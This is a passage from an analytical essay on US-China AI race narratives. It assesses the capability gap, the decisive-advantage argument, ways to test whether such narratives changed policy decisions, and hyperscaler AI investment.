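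An estimate like this converts a difference in scores into time. If a Chinese model reaches a score in December that the best American model first reached in September, the gap is three months. The result depends heavily on what the researcher compares:

- **Open and closed models.** These estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind on Raschka's calculation. Nobody would conclude that America was six months behind itself.
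- **Released models.** Leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead is probably longer than the public one. Chinese companies may also be holding models back.
- **The choice of tests.** A broad index averages over many skills. A government worried about cyberattacks should care more about Epoch AI's figure than about Raschka's.

We also can't tell much about the difference in ability from the number of months unless we know how quickly models are improving. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every four months, a leader three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival can (2^(3/4)), and a leader seven months ahead about 3.4 times as long. If the doubling took a year, a leader three months ahead could handle tasks only about 1.2 times as long. When progress speeds up, the gap in ability can therefore grow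 even if the gap in months stays the same.

Distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes the gap harder to interpret. USCC's *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026) notes that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have faced accusations of large-scale distillation. If their progress depends on American models, they could stay close behind without being able to overtake them. A three-month gap would then show that Chinese companies are good at catching up, but not that they are about to win.

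So the contest is close for customers, who can buy or download a nearly equal model. Caixin Global reports that in March, Chinese developers made seven of the 28 highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis's index. Whether the contest is also close in the winner-take-all sense depends on what happens at the frontier. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, judged in September that a Chinese breakthrough in self-improving AI did not yet appear imminent.

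### Whether the first to arrive would stay ahead

The winner-take-all version of the race narrative assumes that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that the argument for racing rests on several unstated premises that need separate support, beginning with the claim that any AI could give a superpower such an advantage.

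The usual argument relies on an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research. Gains in software could spread to chip design and manufacturing, which would supply more computing power for the next round. Eventually the same systems would speed up the rest of science, including weapons research. Some writers fear that the leading country could then neutralise an opponent's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

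Many AI researchers take seriously the possibility that AI will greatly speed up technological progress. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which more than half gave at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

If AI progress sped up tenfold, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of ordinary progress, but it wouldn't necessarily last. A follower that went through the same acceleration three months later would still be only three months behind, and it would catch up once progress slowed. The lead would become permanent only if the leader used those months to stop the follower, or if the process increasingly favoured the leader, for example because it owned more chips. People who defend the winner-take-all version of the race narrative often don't explain why either would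 happen.

There are several other objections:

- **Copying.** Späth finds that open models have consistently caught up with the frontier within months. The leader could prevent distillation by keeping its best model in house, but only by giving up the revenue from selling it.
- **Espionage.** Spies could take what the leader doesn't sell. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese developers to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, just as the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own four years after the American one.
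- **Slow adoption.** A brilliant weapon design still has to go through procurement, factories and training.
- **Countermeasures.** The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with measures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Those who believe in a decisive advantage reply that the past is a poor guide. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* claims that the winner's period of monopoly is now "near infinity", and fatal for the loser. Späth also calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post", despite his finding about open models. Nobody knows what a machine much cleverer than us could invent, so nobody can settle this. Rendall and colleagues compare the question to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt both confident dismissals of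 a decisive advantage and confident plans to win one.

Believing in the advantage also makes it harder to gain, because a frightened rival may attack first. Triolo suggests that China might move against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips, or that either side might attack the other's data centres. Sarah Kreps argues instead that faster development of AGI could improve strategic stability, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

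In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives a different reason to value a lead. He argues that a country well ahead can slow down to make its systems safe, while a close race forces everyone to take risks. The logic is sound, but it applies only when the lead is large, and public estimates now put the gap at months.

### The "dangerous fiction"

The best-known argument against the race narrative is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's, in a chapter called "The most dangerous fiction". He writes that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win", and he finds only one country trying. He calls the fiction dangerous because it could bring about the race it describes. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that China's leaders had not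 made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan-style project. The government was also supporting open-source models and setting up a safety association.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) wrote in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race "also reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's announcement that it wanted to lead. But on the public record up to 2025, ÓhÉigeartaigh's case against the winner-take-all version of the race narrative was largely right.

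The best reply is that governments hide their intentions and can change them quickly, so a public denial is almost no evidence that a government isn't racing. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Liang, 2026), published in the state magazine Beijing Review, questioned the idea of a race, but a government racing in secret would be happy to publish the same article. Reuters also reported that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, a sign of growing secrecy.

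However, a secret programme to match the leading American companies would be much harder to hide than a motive, because it would need enormous numbers of advanced chips, along with power stations and staff. Chinese developers are already short of chips.

A stronger objection is that China's position could change quickly. In September 2026, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) still described Chinese officials as focused on control and on spreading AI through the domestic economy. In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on such risks in so authoritative an outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take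 it as the journal's own view. But it brought ideas that had seemed foreign to Beijing into the Party's leading journal. The same blogger has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

If Beijing did decide to race, its companies would start only months behind. The danger is therefore real, but Beijing might still be persuaded not to start. Claiming that China is already racing rules out that possibility and makes American restraint look pointless.

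Restraint can look pointless even to people who accept that China isn't racing. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. The argument requires only that China keep developing AI at its own pace. Rapley thinks Beijing intends to do this because it sees runaway AI as an American problem for Americans to fix.

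The timing of the evidence also matters. Chinese talk of self-improving AI in 2026 can't explain American decisions in 2022, when no major Chinese national plan had mentioned AGI. Officials who restricted chip sales in October 2022 could have been responding to China's military modernisation or its stated wish to lead in AI. If they were responding to a Chinese race to AGI, they were relying on a forecast.

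## How to tell whether a narrative changed a decision

Shiller, who modelled stories as epidemics, said in his 2017 address that he knew of no controlled experiment showing that changing narratives cause economic fluctuations. He added that the link might be "all reverse causality", meaning that economic events produce the stories. Race narratives raise the same difficulty, because a senator may talk about an AI race to explain a decision he has already made, such as funding AI research or blocking a safety bill.

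Shiller treats narratives as causes partly because each starts with one person or a small group, so its timing depends heavily on chance. This argument suits some race narratives better than others. Leopold Aschenbrenner might easily never have written *Situational Awareness*, but thousands of Americans could have worked out for themselves that their country was competing with China.

### Cause, justification or shared cause

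A narrative changed a decision if the decision-makers would have chosen differently with the same facts but without the narrative. Nobody can observe what they would have chosen, so researchers have to infer it.

Suppose officials talk about an AI race and then restrict chip sales to China. The talk may have persuaded them. They may instead have wanted the restrictions for another reason and used the race to justify them. Or something else, such as China's military modernisation, may have led to both the talk and the restrictions.

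Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that the narrative is used as a sales pitch: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If this is right, the official who proposes a policy need not believe the narrative. It could still have changed the decision, because the proposal might have failed without it. In that case, it would have persuaded the colleagues who voted in favour, even though the sponsor used it only as a justification.

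Someone who distrusts China in general would probably both accept race narratives and support chip controls, even if no narrative had persuaded them. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) hints at this shared cause. In the survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025, 72% rated their concern about China leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they were neither more nor less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that the worry comes from broader views of China.

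These explanations can also combine. The release of DeepSeek's R1 was a real event, but most officials learned what it supposedly meant from other people's accounts. The narrative changed the decision if a different account of the same event would have led to a different one.

### Order in time

Counts of race talk can rule out a narrative as a cause of a decision if it spread only afterward. If the talk rose before the decision was announced, it still may not have influenced officials, because governments often prepare the public for a choice they have already made. The relevant date is when officials settled on the policy, which can be months before they announced it.

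Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used timing to study who leads whom in American discussion of AI. He collected three sets of texts from January 2017 to December 2019:

- 4.9 million Twitter messages from the public with the hashtag #AI
- 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress
- 5,773 *New York Times* articles containing "artificial intelligence"

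Lists of keywords then identified three frames: innovation, ethics and competition, which mostly meant losing to China.

Schiff added up the messages for each week and tested whether unusually busy weeks for one group went with unusually busy weeks for another. He used an ARIMA model, a regression that allows for drift in the weekly totals over time. The percentages below are the rise in Congress's weekly messages, relative to its average, when attention from the public or the newspaper was one standard deviation higher. The p-value is the chance of finding a link at least that strong if none existed.

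| Frame | Link from the public to Congress | Link from *The New York Times* to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 22.4% (p = 0.003) | 13.1% (p = 0.024) |
| Innovation | 20.2% (p = 0.015) | 18.0% (p = 0.012) |
| Ethics | 13.1% (p = 0.149) | 13.6% (p = 0.079) |
| Competition | 3.7% (p = 0.733) | 3.7% (p = 0.736) |

This regression compares events in the same week, so it can't show which came first. Schiff therefore also ran a vector autoregression, which predicts each group's messages from those of all three groups in the previous two weeks. The pattern was similar. Public attention explained about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress had no comparable influence on the public. Again, he found no sign that the public influenced Congress's use of the competition frame.

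Yet the share of Congress's AI messages that used the competition frame rose from almost none to about a quarter over those three years, so members seem to have picked it up somewhere else. Schiff suggests that they may listen to military and geopolitical experts. That would fit the history of the narrative's promoters, who took it straight to hearings and commissions. But members could equally have been reacting to China's 2017 plan, since the model leaves out outside events.

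The finding of no influence is also fairly weak, because Congress sent only 187 messages with the competition frame in three years, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The keyword lists may be too broad, since they put 69% of the *New York Times* articles in the competition frame, against about 3% in the stricter Georgetown count. The study also measures what members of Congress posted, not how they voted.

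### Comparison

Another test is to compare the decisions of people who had the same facts but heard different stories. *Causal Narratives*, a paper in experimental economics, explains why their decisions might differ. Parents notice that teenagers who use social media more are also more depressed. If depression drives teenagers online, a ban won't help them. But parents who accept the story that social media causes depression will see the same pattern as a reason for a ban.

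The rise in American and Chinese AI investment is similarly ambiguous. American restraint might slow China down if each country is reacting to the other, but it would do much less if companies in both are reacting to the same technical advances. The spending data look alike in both cases, so whether a government thinks restraint is worth trying can depend on which narrative it believes.

Good comparisons are hard to find because people who hear different stories usually differ in other ways too. American officials and Chinese state media drew opposite lessons from the chip that DeepSeek used, but their interests also conflicted. Comparing companies in the same industry and year, as Flynn and Sastry did, removes some of these differences. For governments, the best comparisons are between allies who share intelligence about China, or between successive leaders of one country.

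### Experiments on the public

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign who reads a message, so readers and non-readers should be alike in everything else. This rules out both reverse causation and a shared cause. But most experiments measure opinions just after a single reading.

The most direct test of race messages is GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019. Researchers told every respondent that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news items. One urged America to invest heavily to stay ahead. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking. Everyone then rated the policies of spending more on military AI and working hard to cooperate with China.

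The call to stay ahead had no clear effect on either policy. The Hawking warning did little. The Musk warning reduced agreement with more military spending by 27%, but this was the only clear effect in six comparisons, so it could partly be luck. Because the comparison group also read that an arms race was beginning, the experiment can't show how people respond to hearing the race narrative for the first time, only that adding a call to stay ahead had little further effect.

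More recent experiments tend to vary who owns the technology. In a 2025 pilot study, *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should restrict or encourage the use of either AI or electric vehicles. Some respondents, chosen at random, were told that the technology's owner was a foreign country "competing with our country on an international scale". Foreign ownership lowered support for encouraging the technology by 0.58 points, about half a standard deviation. In a slightly different analysis, the estimate fell to 0.39 and was no longer statistically significant, as often happens with such a small sample.

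Cheng (2026) reports a larger research programme in which "techno-nationalist threat signals" made people feel less warmly towards a foreign AI system. That change in feeling is very different from wanting to relax safety rules at home.

Polls come closer to that question, although they lack a comparison group. America's New Majority Project, which polls for political advocacy, asked Americans the same question before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, while support for limits fell from 66% to 50%. Some respondents may have changed their minds, but they could also have guessed what the pollster wanted to hear. We can't tell how much each contributed, because nobody answered the question twice without the prompt.

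Even after that prompt, more people wanted limits than speed. Similarly, in an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority chose stricter rules even if America might lose its lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The exact question matters. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, none of which isolated race wording. I wouldn't reduce these polls to a single number, but they suggest that a race message can move a sizeable minority and seldom reverses the majority.

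### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, measured how people behave in a race rather than what they think about one. They recruited 338 people online to play in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more units of experimental currency per round than Safe, whatever the rival did.

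The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead won 100 units, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability was:

setback risk = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

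Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people did not. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict the choice of Unsafe either. Looking at the data afterwards, the researchers found that the rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just done so (e^0.64 ≈ 1.9). Players who were ahead also tended to take fewer risks, though this was only just significant in one analysis and not significant in another.

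These patterns emerged after the planned tests failed, so they need a new experiment to confirm them. They suggest that people's beliefs about a rival can affect how careful they are, which is how a false race narrative could do harm. But every pair really was in a race. To measure the effect of the story, researchers would have to keep the payoffs the same and describe the game to only half the players as a race.

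### From the public to officials and executives

Evidence so far suggests that officials and survey respondents differ less in how easily they are swayed than one might expect, given that officials know more about policy. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) revisited a comparison of experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. Effect sizes differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of 162 cases (11.7%). However, samples of elites are usually small, and a small sample can hide a real difference.

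*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment that sent emails about AI to all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States in late 2021. Some legislators received a story, such as one about growing competition between America and China or one about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information, and a comparison group received only basic facts about the organisation that sent the email.

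Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely than the comparison group to click a link or sign up for a webinar. Expert information worked about as well. Stories about economic and geopolitical competition drew about as much engagement as stories about ethics and social harm. The experiment measured only clicks and sign-ups, so it can't show whether the stories changed any votes.

For executives, the best evidence comes from an experiment that told companies about their rivals. In late 2025, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries for *Innovation without borders*. Most firms underestimated how many similar firms had invested in AI. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half the correct figures for their own country and for Germany, France and Italy. Those firms then planned to devote 10.1% of their investment to AI over the next year, compared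 with 8.3% for the others.

Nearly all of this effect came from domestic rivals. When firms expected one percentage point more of their domestic rivals to invest in AI, they raised their own planned share by 0.57 points. News about foreign rivals had no significant effect. Fear of falling behind is one explanation, and the response was stronger in more competitive markets. Firms may also have concluded that AI must be useful if similar companies were buying it.

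An earlier experiment on about 3,000 Italian firms gives reason for caution. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) found that news about rivals raised plans to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI. Respondents were often the owner, chief executive or finance chief, so the results do describe real executives. But most of them run ordinary firms that buy AI and aren't deciding whether to delay a frontier model, and firms may not carry out the plans they report in a survey.

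If a race narrative shifts the public's choices, it probably shifts those of officials and executives in the same direction, but perhaps not by the same amount. A national security official has heard race narratives hundreds of times, so one more message might change nothing even if years of them had already changed a great deal. Officials also decide in groups, with input from lawyers, lobbyists and classified briefings. Even an experiment showing that a narrative can change choices doesn't show that it changed a particular decision.

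### Process tracing

To explain a particular decision, researchers use process tracing, in which they follow documents and testimony step by step from a supposed cause to the decision. They ask who heard the narrative and when, which options officials considered, and why they rejected some of them.

The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the narrative had mattered than if it had not:

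new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the narrative mattered) ÷ P(evidence if it did not)

Private records are stronger evidence than public speeches that a narrative changed a decision. Suppose the odds that the AI race narrative did so start out even, and a minister then mentions the race at a press conference. Ministers would probably do that either way, so the chance might be 90% if the narrative mattered and 80% if it did not. The odds would rise only to about 1.1 to 1. Now suppose a historian instead finds a private memo, written before the decision, in which officials reject a milder option because China would otherwise get there first. The chance of finding such a memo might be 20% if the narrative mattered and 2% if it did not, which would raise even odds to 10 to 1. These numbers are only illustrations.

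Failing to find the memo is much weaker evidence. With the same numbers, it lowers the probability that the narrative mattered only from 50% to about 45%, because most such memos never come to light.

Other evidence can count against a claim but does little to support it. For example, a narrative cannot have influenced a decision if the decision-makers had not heard it beforehand. Showing that they had heard it adds little support, because by 2022 nearly everyone in Washington had heard some version of it.

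The main weakness of process tracing is that researchers often can't see the documents it relies on. Governments keep the relevant papers closed for decades, and companies may never open theirs. For recent decisions, researchers depend on interviews with people who want to look wise. Interview statements are more useful when they embarrass the speaker or when several people separately gave the same account.

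### The missile gap

The records of one case, the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, are now open. In late 1957, after Sputnik, an official American panel urged President Eisenhower to spend tens of billions of dollars more on missiles and shelters. In 1958 American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

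The order of events only partly supports the claim that a false story caused the American missile build-up. Eisenhower made long-range missiles a top national priority in 1955, and the Navy's Polaris missile programme began in 1956, both before Sputnik.

Comparing the two presidents also makes the influence of the missile gap narrative harder to judge. Eisenhower had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes and doubted the alarm. He sped up some missile programmes but rejected most of the panel's proposed spending. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minutemen.

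The build-up continued after the narrative behind it had collapsed, perhaps because contracts, commands and plans already depended on the spending. Kennedy had other reasons to want these missiles. They were harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers, and the Air Force was pressing for many more. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal, which suggests that genuine uncertainty contributed as well as the narrative. The narrative probably affected the speed and size of the build-up more than the decision to have one.

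### Grading the evidence

These tests differ in what they can establish, so a claim that a race narrative changed a decision needs more than one of them.

| Grade | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Strong | Decision-makers heard the narrative before they chose. Private records or credible testimony show that it changed their choice. The main rival explanations predict a different choice, date or scale. |
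| Partial | The order in time fits, and a document, comparison or experiment points to some influence. But a real rivalry, a commercial motive or domestic politics could have produced much the same decision. |
| Weak | Decision-makers used race language in public, or the narrative's promoters asked for the decision. Nothing further connects the narrative to the choice. |

Weak evidence gives someone who doubts that a narrative influenced a decision no good reason to change their mind. But it doesn't show that the narrative had no influence, particularly when the papers are still secret.

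The evidence that a narrative changed a decision may be stronger for some parts of the decision than for others, such as whether to act, when, and on what scale. The main American missile programmes began before the missile gap narrative, which is evidence against the claim that the narrative started them. There is partial evidence that it made them larger.

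## Investment in AI

Race narratives may have added to what companies and governments would have spent on AI anyway, much as fear of a missile gap added to spending on missiles. AI spending is very large, and almost all of it is private.

### What companies and the Pentagon spend

Capital spending is the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The biggest spenders on AI are hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest fleets of data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives their combined capital spending for each year.

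| Year | Capital spending (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 |
| 2021 | 131 |
| 2022 | 159 |
| 2023 | 154 |
| 2024 | 241 |
| 2025 | 416 |

Analysts forecast $777 billion for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that the companies' own plans for 2026 also grew during the year. The 2025 figures below come from *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, an annual review on the same website, Platformonomics.

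| Company | Spent in 2025 ($bn) | Planned for 2026, as of January ($bn) | Planned for 2026, as of October ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 91.5 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 416 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, plans up to $88 billion more. That brings the five companies' total to as much as $828 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

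These totals are only a rough measure of AI investment. Epoch AI notes that no company publishes the share that goes to AI. Amazon's figure, for example, includes warehouses and trucks. The totals also omit some AI spending. Meta owns only a fifth of the venture building its Louisiana data centres and will pay to use them, so most of the construction cost is not counted in its capital spending.

The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, more than double its request three years earlier but less than 1% of the hyperscalers' spending. If race narratives raised total AI investment noticeably, they must have done so mostly through companies.

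### The underinvestment argument

A company has to order chips and buildings before it knows how much computing it will need, so it can build too little or too much. In July 2024 a Barclays analyst asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, whether the industry might be overbuilt by the following year. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to the transcript of Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). He said any excess equipment would last a long time and the rest of the business could use it.

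A standard calculation for deciding how much stock to hold shows why this matters. Suppose each unit of capacity that a company lacks costs it u, and each unit that sits idle costs it o. The company should keep building until the chance that it has enough capacity reaches:

u ÷ (u + o)

If a shortage and idle equipment are equally costly, the company should build enough to cover half of the possible outcomes. If a shortage costs three times as much as idle equipment, it should build enough to cover 75% of them, and if it costs nine times as much, 90%.

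Belief in an AI race raises the loss a company expects from building too little computing capacity. A company that runs short of servers ordinarily loses some sales, but one that believes the first to build superintelligence will dominate expects to lose far more. On a podcast in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly was higher. If superintelligence arrived in three years and Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five, Meta would be "out of position" on the most important new technology, he said (Fortune, 2025). The next month he told investors that Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases, according to the transcript of Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025).

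Rivals' plans can then push u up again. A rival with more computing power can serve the customers a company turns away, and may train a better model. Suppose each of two companies adds 50 cents to its plan for every dollar the other adds. If the first decides on its own to spend an extra $10 billion, the second adds $5 billion, the first responds with another $2.5 billion, and so on, for a total of $20 billion. One executive's belief in a race can therefore raise spending at companies whose executives don't share it.

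*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) compares training AI models to educating people, and shows that when scale and network effects magnify the rewards for a better model, companies have reason to overinvest to stay ahead. This is a theoretical result and doesn't show that real companies are overinvesting. Rivalry can also reduce spending. Fernández Domingos and Han cite research in which competition encourages innovation up to a point and discourages it beyond that. A company with little chance of catching up may prefer to save its money.

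The underinvestment argument may also make overbuilding look cheaper than it is. Zuckerberg suggested that Meta could offer spare computing power to other companies, Newsio (2025) reports. That works if Meta alone has built too much, but if every company overbuilds for fear of the others, they will all have spare capacity to sell at once and the price will fall. The investment bank Jefferies has warned that the most likely result of the AI boom is massive destruction of American capital, according to *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026).

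Overbuilding is also much riskier for some companies than for others. Dario Amodei has argued forcefully that democracies must build powerful AI first. Yet in February 2026 he explained Anthropic's cautious spending by saying that if its growth came a year later than he forecast, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Google and Meta can pay for a mistake out of advertising profits. Belief in a race is therefore not enough to make a company spend heavily on infrastructure.

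A company can also have a huge capital budget without believing it is in a race. Even with no competitors, it would build plenty of capacity if it expected strong demand and lost more from turning customers away than from idle machines. Pichai's answer is good evidence that he thought building too little was a worse mistake than building too much, but it only weakly suggests that a race narrative was the reason.

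### Rivals at home and rivals in China

When executives defend their spending to investors, they rarely mention China. Pichai did not mention it in his 2024 answer, and neither did Zuckerberg in his opening remarks in October 2025, when he said he wanted to establish Meta as "the leading frontier AI lab". Ruth Porat, then Alphabet's finance chief, came close to a race narrative on the 2024 call when she said that businesses and governments that don't focus on technological advancement "will be left behind", but she named no rival.

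The winner-take-all version is also hard to find on some calls. Fitzgerald, who counts how often executives say "superintelligence", found no mentions on Amazon's or Google's calls for October 2026, although these companies have the two largest spending plans. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, talked about revenue, predicting that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years.

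Journalists often added the race framing themselves. Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) explains the spending as Meta's effort to be a leader in "a fast-moving AI race", but it quotes Zuckerberg as saying "We want to make sure we’re not underinvesting". Fortune (2025) described Amazon's plans as part of an "AI infrastructure arms race". A count based on news about earnings calls would therefore make executives look keener on race narratives than the transcripts do.

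Zuckerberg did cite foreign competition when he wrote about regulation. In an August 2026 essay, he warned that any policy that slowed American model releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Executives have good reason to talk about profits to shareholders, so not mentioning China on an earnings call doesn't prove that China played no part in an investment decision. But the pattern suggests that executives invoke China mainly to influence governments.

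The timing of the spending also suggests that companies were responding to domestic rivals. The race with China had been a common theme in Washington since 2018, yet hyperscalers' spending fell slightly in 2023. It took off only after OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had shown how popular AI could be. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, moved first and raised its spending by 45% in 2023, while Amazon's cloud business and Meta cut theirs. Platformonomics notes that Google took more than a year to speed up its spending, even though ChatGPT had set off an internal "Code Red".

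This sequence looks like companies reacting to one another, but it would look much the same if ChatGPT had separately convinced each of them that customers wanted AI, and some had taken longer to order the equipment.

Google's later success is some evidence against a strong winner-take-all view of competition between companies. In January 2026, *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026) listed Google among the companies whose models had been ahead of Meta's in 2025. Google recovered from a slow start, but it already owned a great deal of computing power, and a company without it might not have recovered.

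### January 2025 as a test

Nvidia lost about $593 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1 and investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Executives had a good reason to cut their plans if they shared this fear, so their later decisions are a test of whether they did.

Meta and Amazon did not cut their spending plans after Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025. Meta had said the week before that it would spend $60–65 billion that year. Two days after the fall, Mark Zuckerberg kept that plan because he expected the ability to build on such a scale to be an advantage, though he admitted "it's possible we'll learn otherwise at some point", SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. On 6 February, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company would spend about $100 billion or more, at least 20% above its 2024 figure. By October, Amazon's forecast was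 about $125 billion, according to CIO Dive, and Meta's was $70–72 billion. Both companies spent more than those forecasts by Platformonomics' measure, which includes some leased equipment.

R1's release in January 2025 also left no obvious break in the trend. Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle grew by about 72% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 if that trend continued, which is close to what the companies now plan. Fitting one growth rate to the whole period isn't a formal test of whether R1 changed spending, but a large jump or fall should have been visible.

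At least three explanations fit these decisions.

DeepSeek's R1 showed that a Chinese company was closer behind American ones than many Americans had assumed, so an executive who feared losing a race with China should have raised spending and given the race as the reason. Zuckerberg came nearest to this on Meta's January call. Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business* reports that he called it important for the open standard in AI to be American and said the recent news had strengthened his conviction. But he was defending Meta's policy of releasing its models openly. Asked what DeepSeek meant for capital spending, he said it was too early to have a strong opinion.

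Microsoft's behaviour fits the China explanation even less well. In late 2024, before R1, the company slowed construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of data-centre capacity and told investors its spending growth would slow. It reversed that guidance a quarter later. Platformonomics points out that Microsoft was renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI at the time, which could explain the pause without any change in its view of China.

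On 29 January Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that as AI became more efficient and accessible "we will see exponentially more demand", according to Microsoft's transcript of the earnings call. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said much the same the following week, GeekWire reports.

The argument requires use to rise by more than costs fall. Nadella said that Microsoft typically got more than twice as much computing for its money from each hardware generation and more than ten times as much from the software improvements in each generation of models. Together, those gains would cut the cost of serving a request to about a twentieth, so total spending would rise only if the number of requests grew more than twentyfold. That growth is possible for a new technology. Nadella had an obvious motive to predict it, since Microsoft had just spent tens of billions of dollars on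 equipment, but he was also describing savings the company had seen for years. An efficient Chinese model would therefore have surprised him less than it surprised Nvidia's shareholders.

Expected demand is the explanation that the later figures support best, at least for companies that rent out computing power. Microsoft was already short of data-centre capacity in January 2025, Data Center Dynamics reports. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, later said the company was buying processors for contracts it had already signed (CRN, *Microsoft Q2 Earnings*). Google's cloud revenue grew by 82% in the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

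Demand explains Meta's spending less well. The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI* says that Meta has mostly been building for itself, while its competitors rent capacity to thousands of other companies. Yet Meta put 44% of its revenue into capital spending in 2025, a higher share than Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Its executives could cite some returns, such as a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook that they credited to AI recommendations. But Meta's chief executive was also the most open about the consequences of being late to superintelligence, so Meta is the company most likely to have spent more because of a race narrative.

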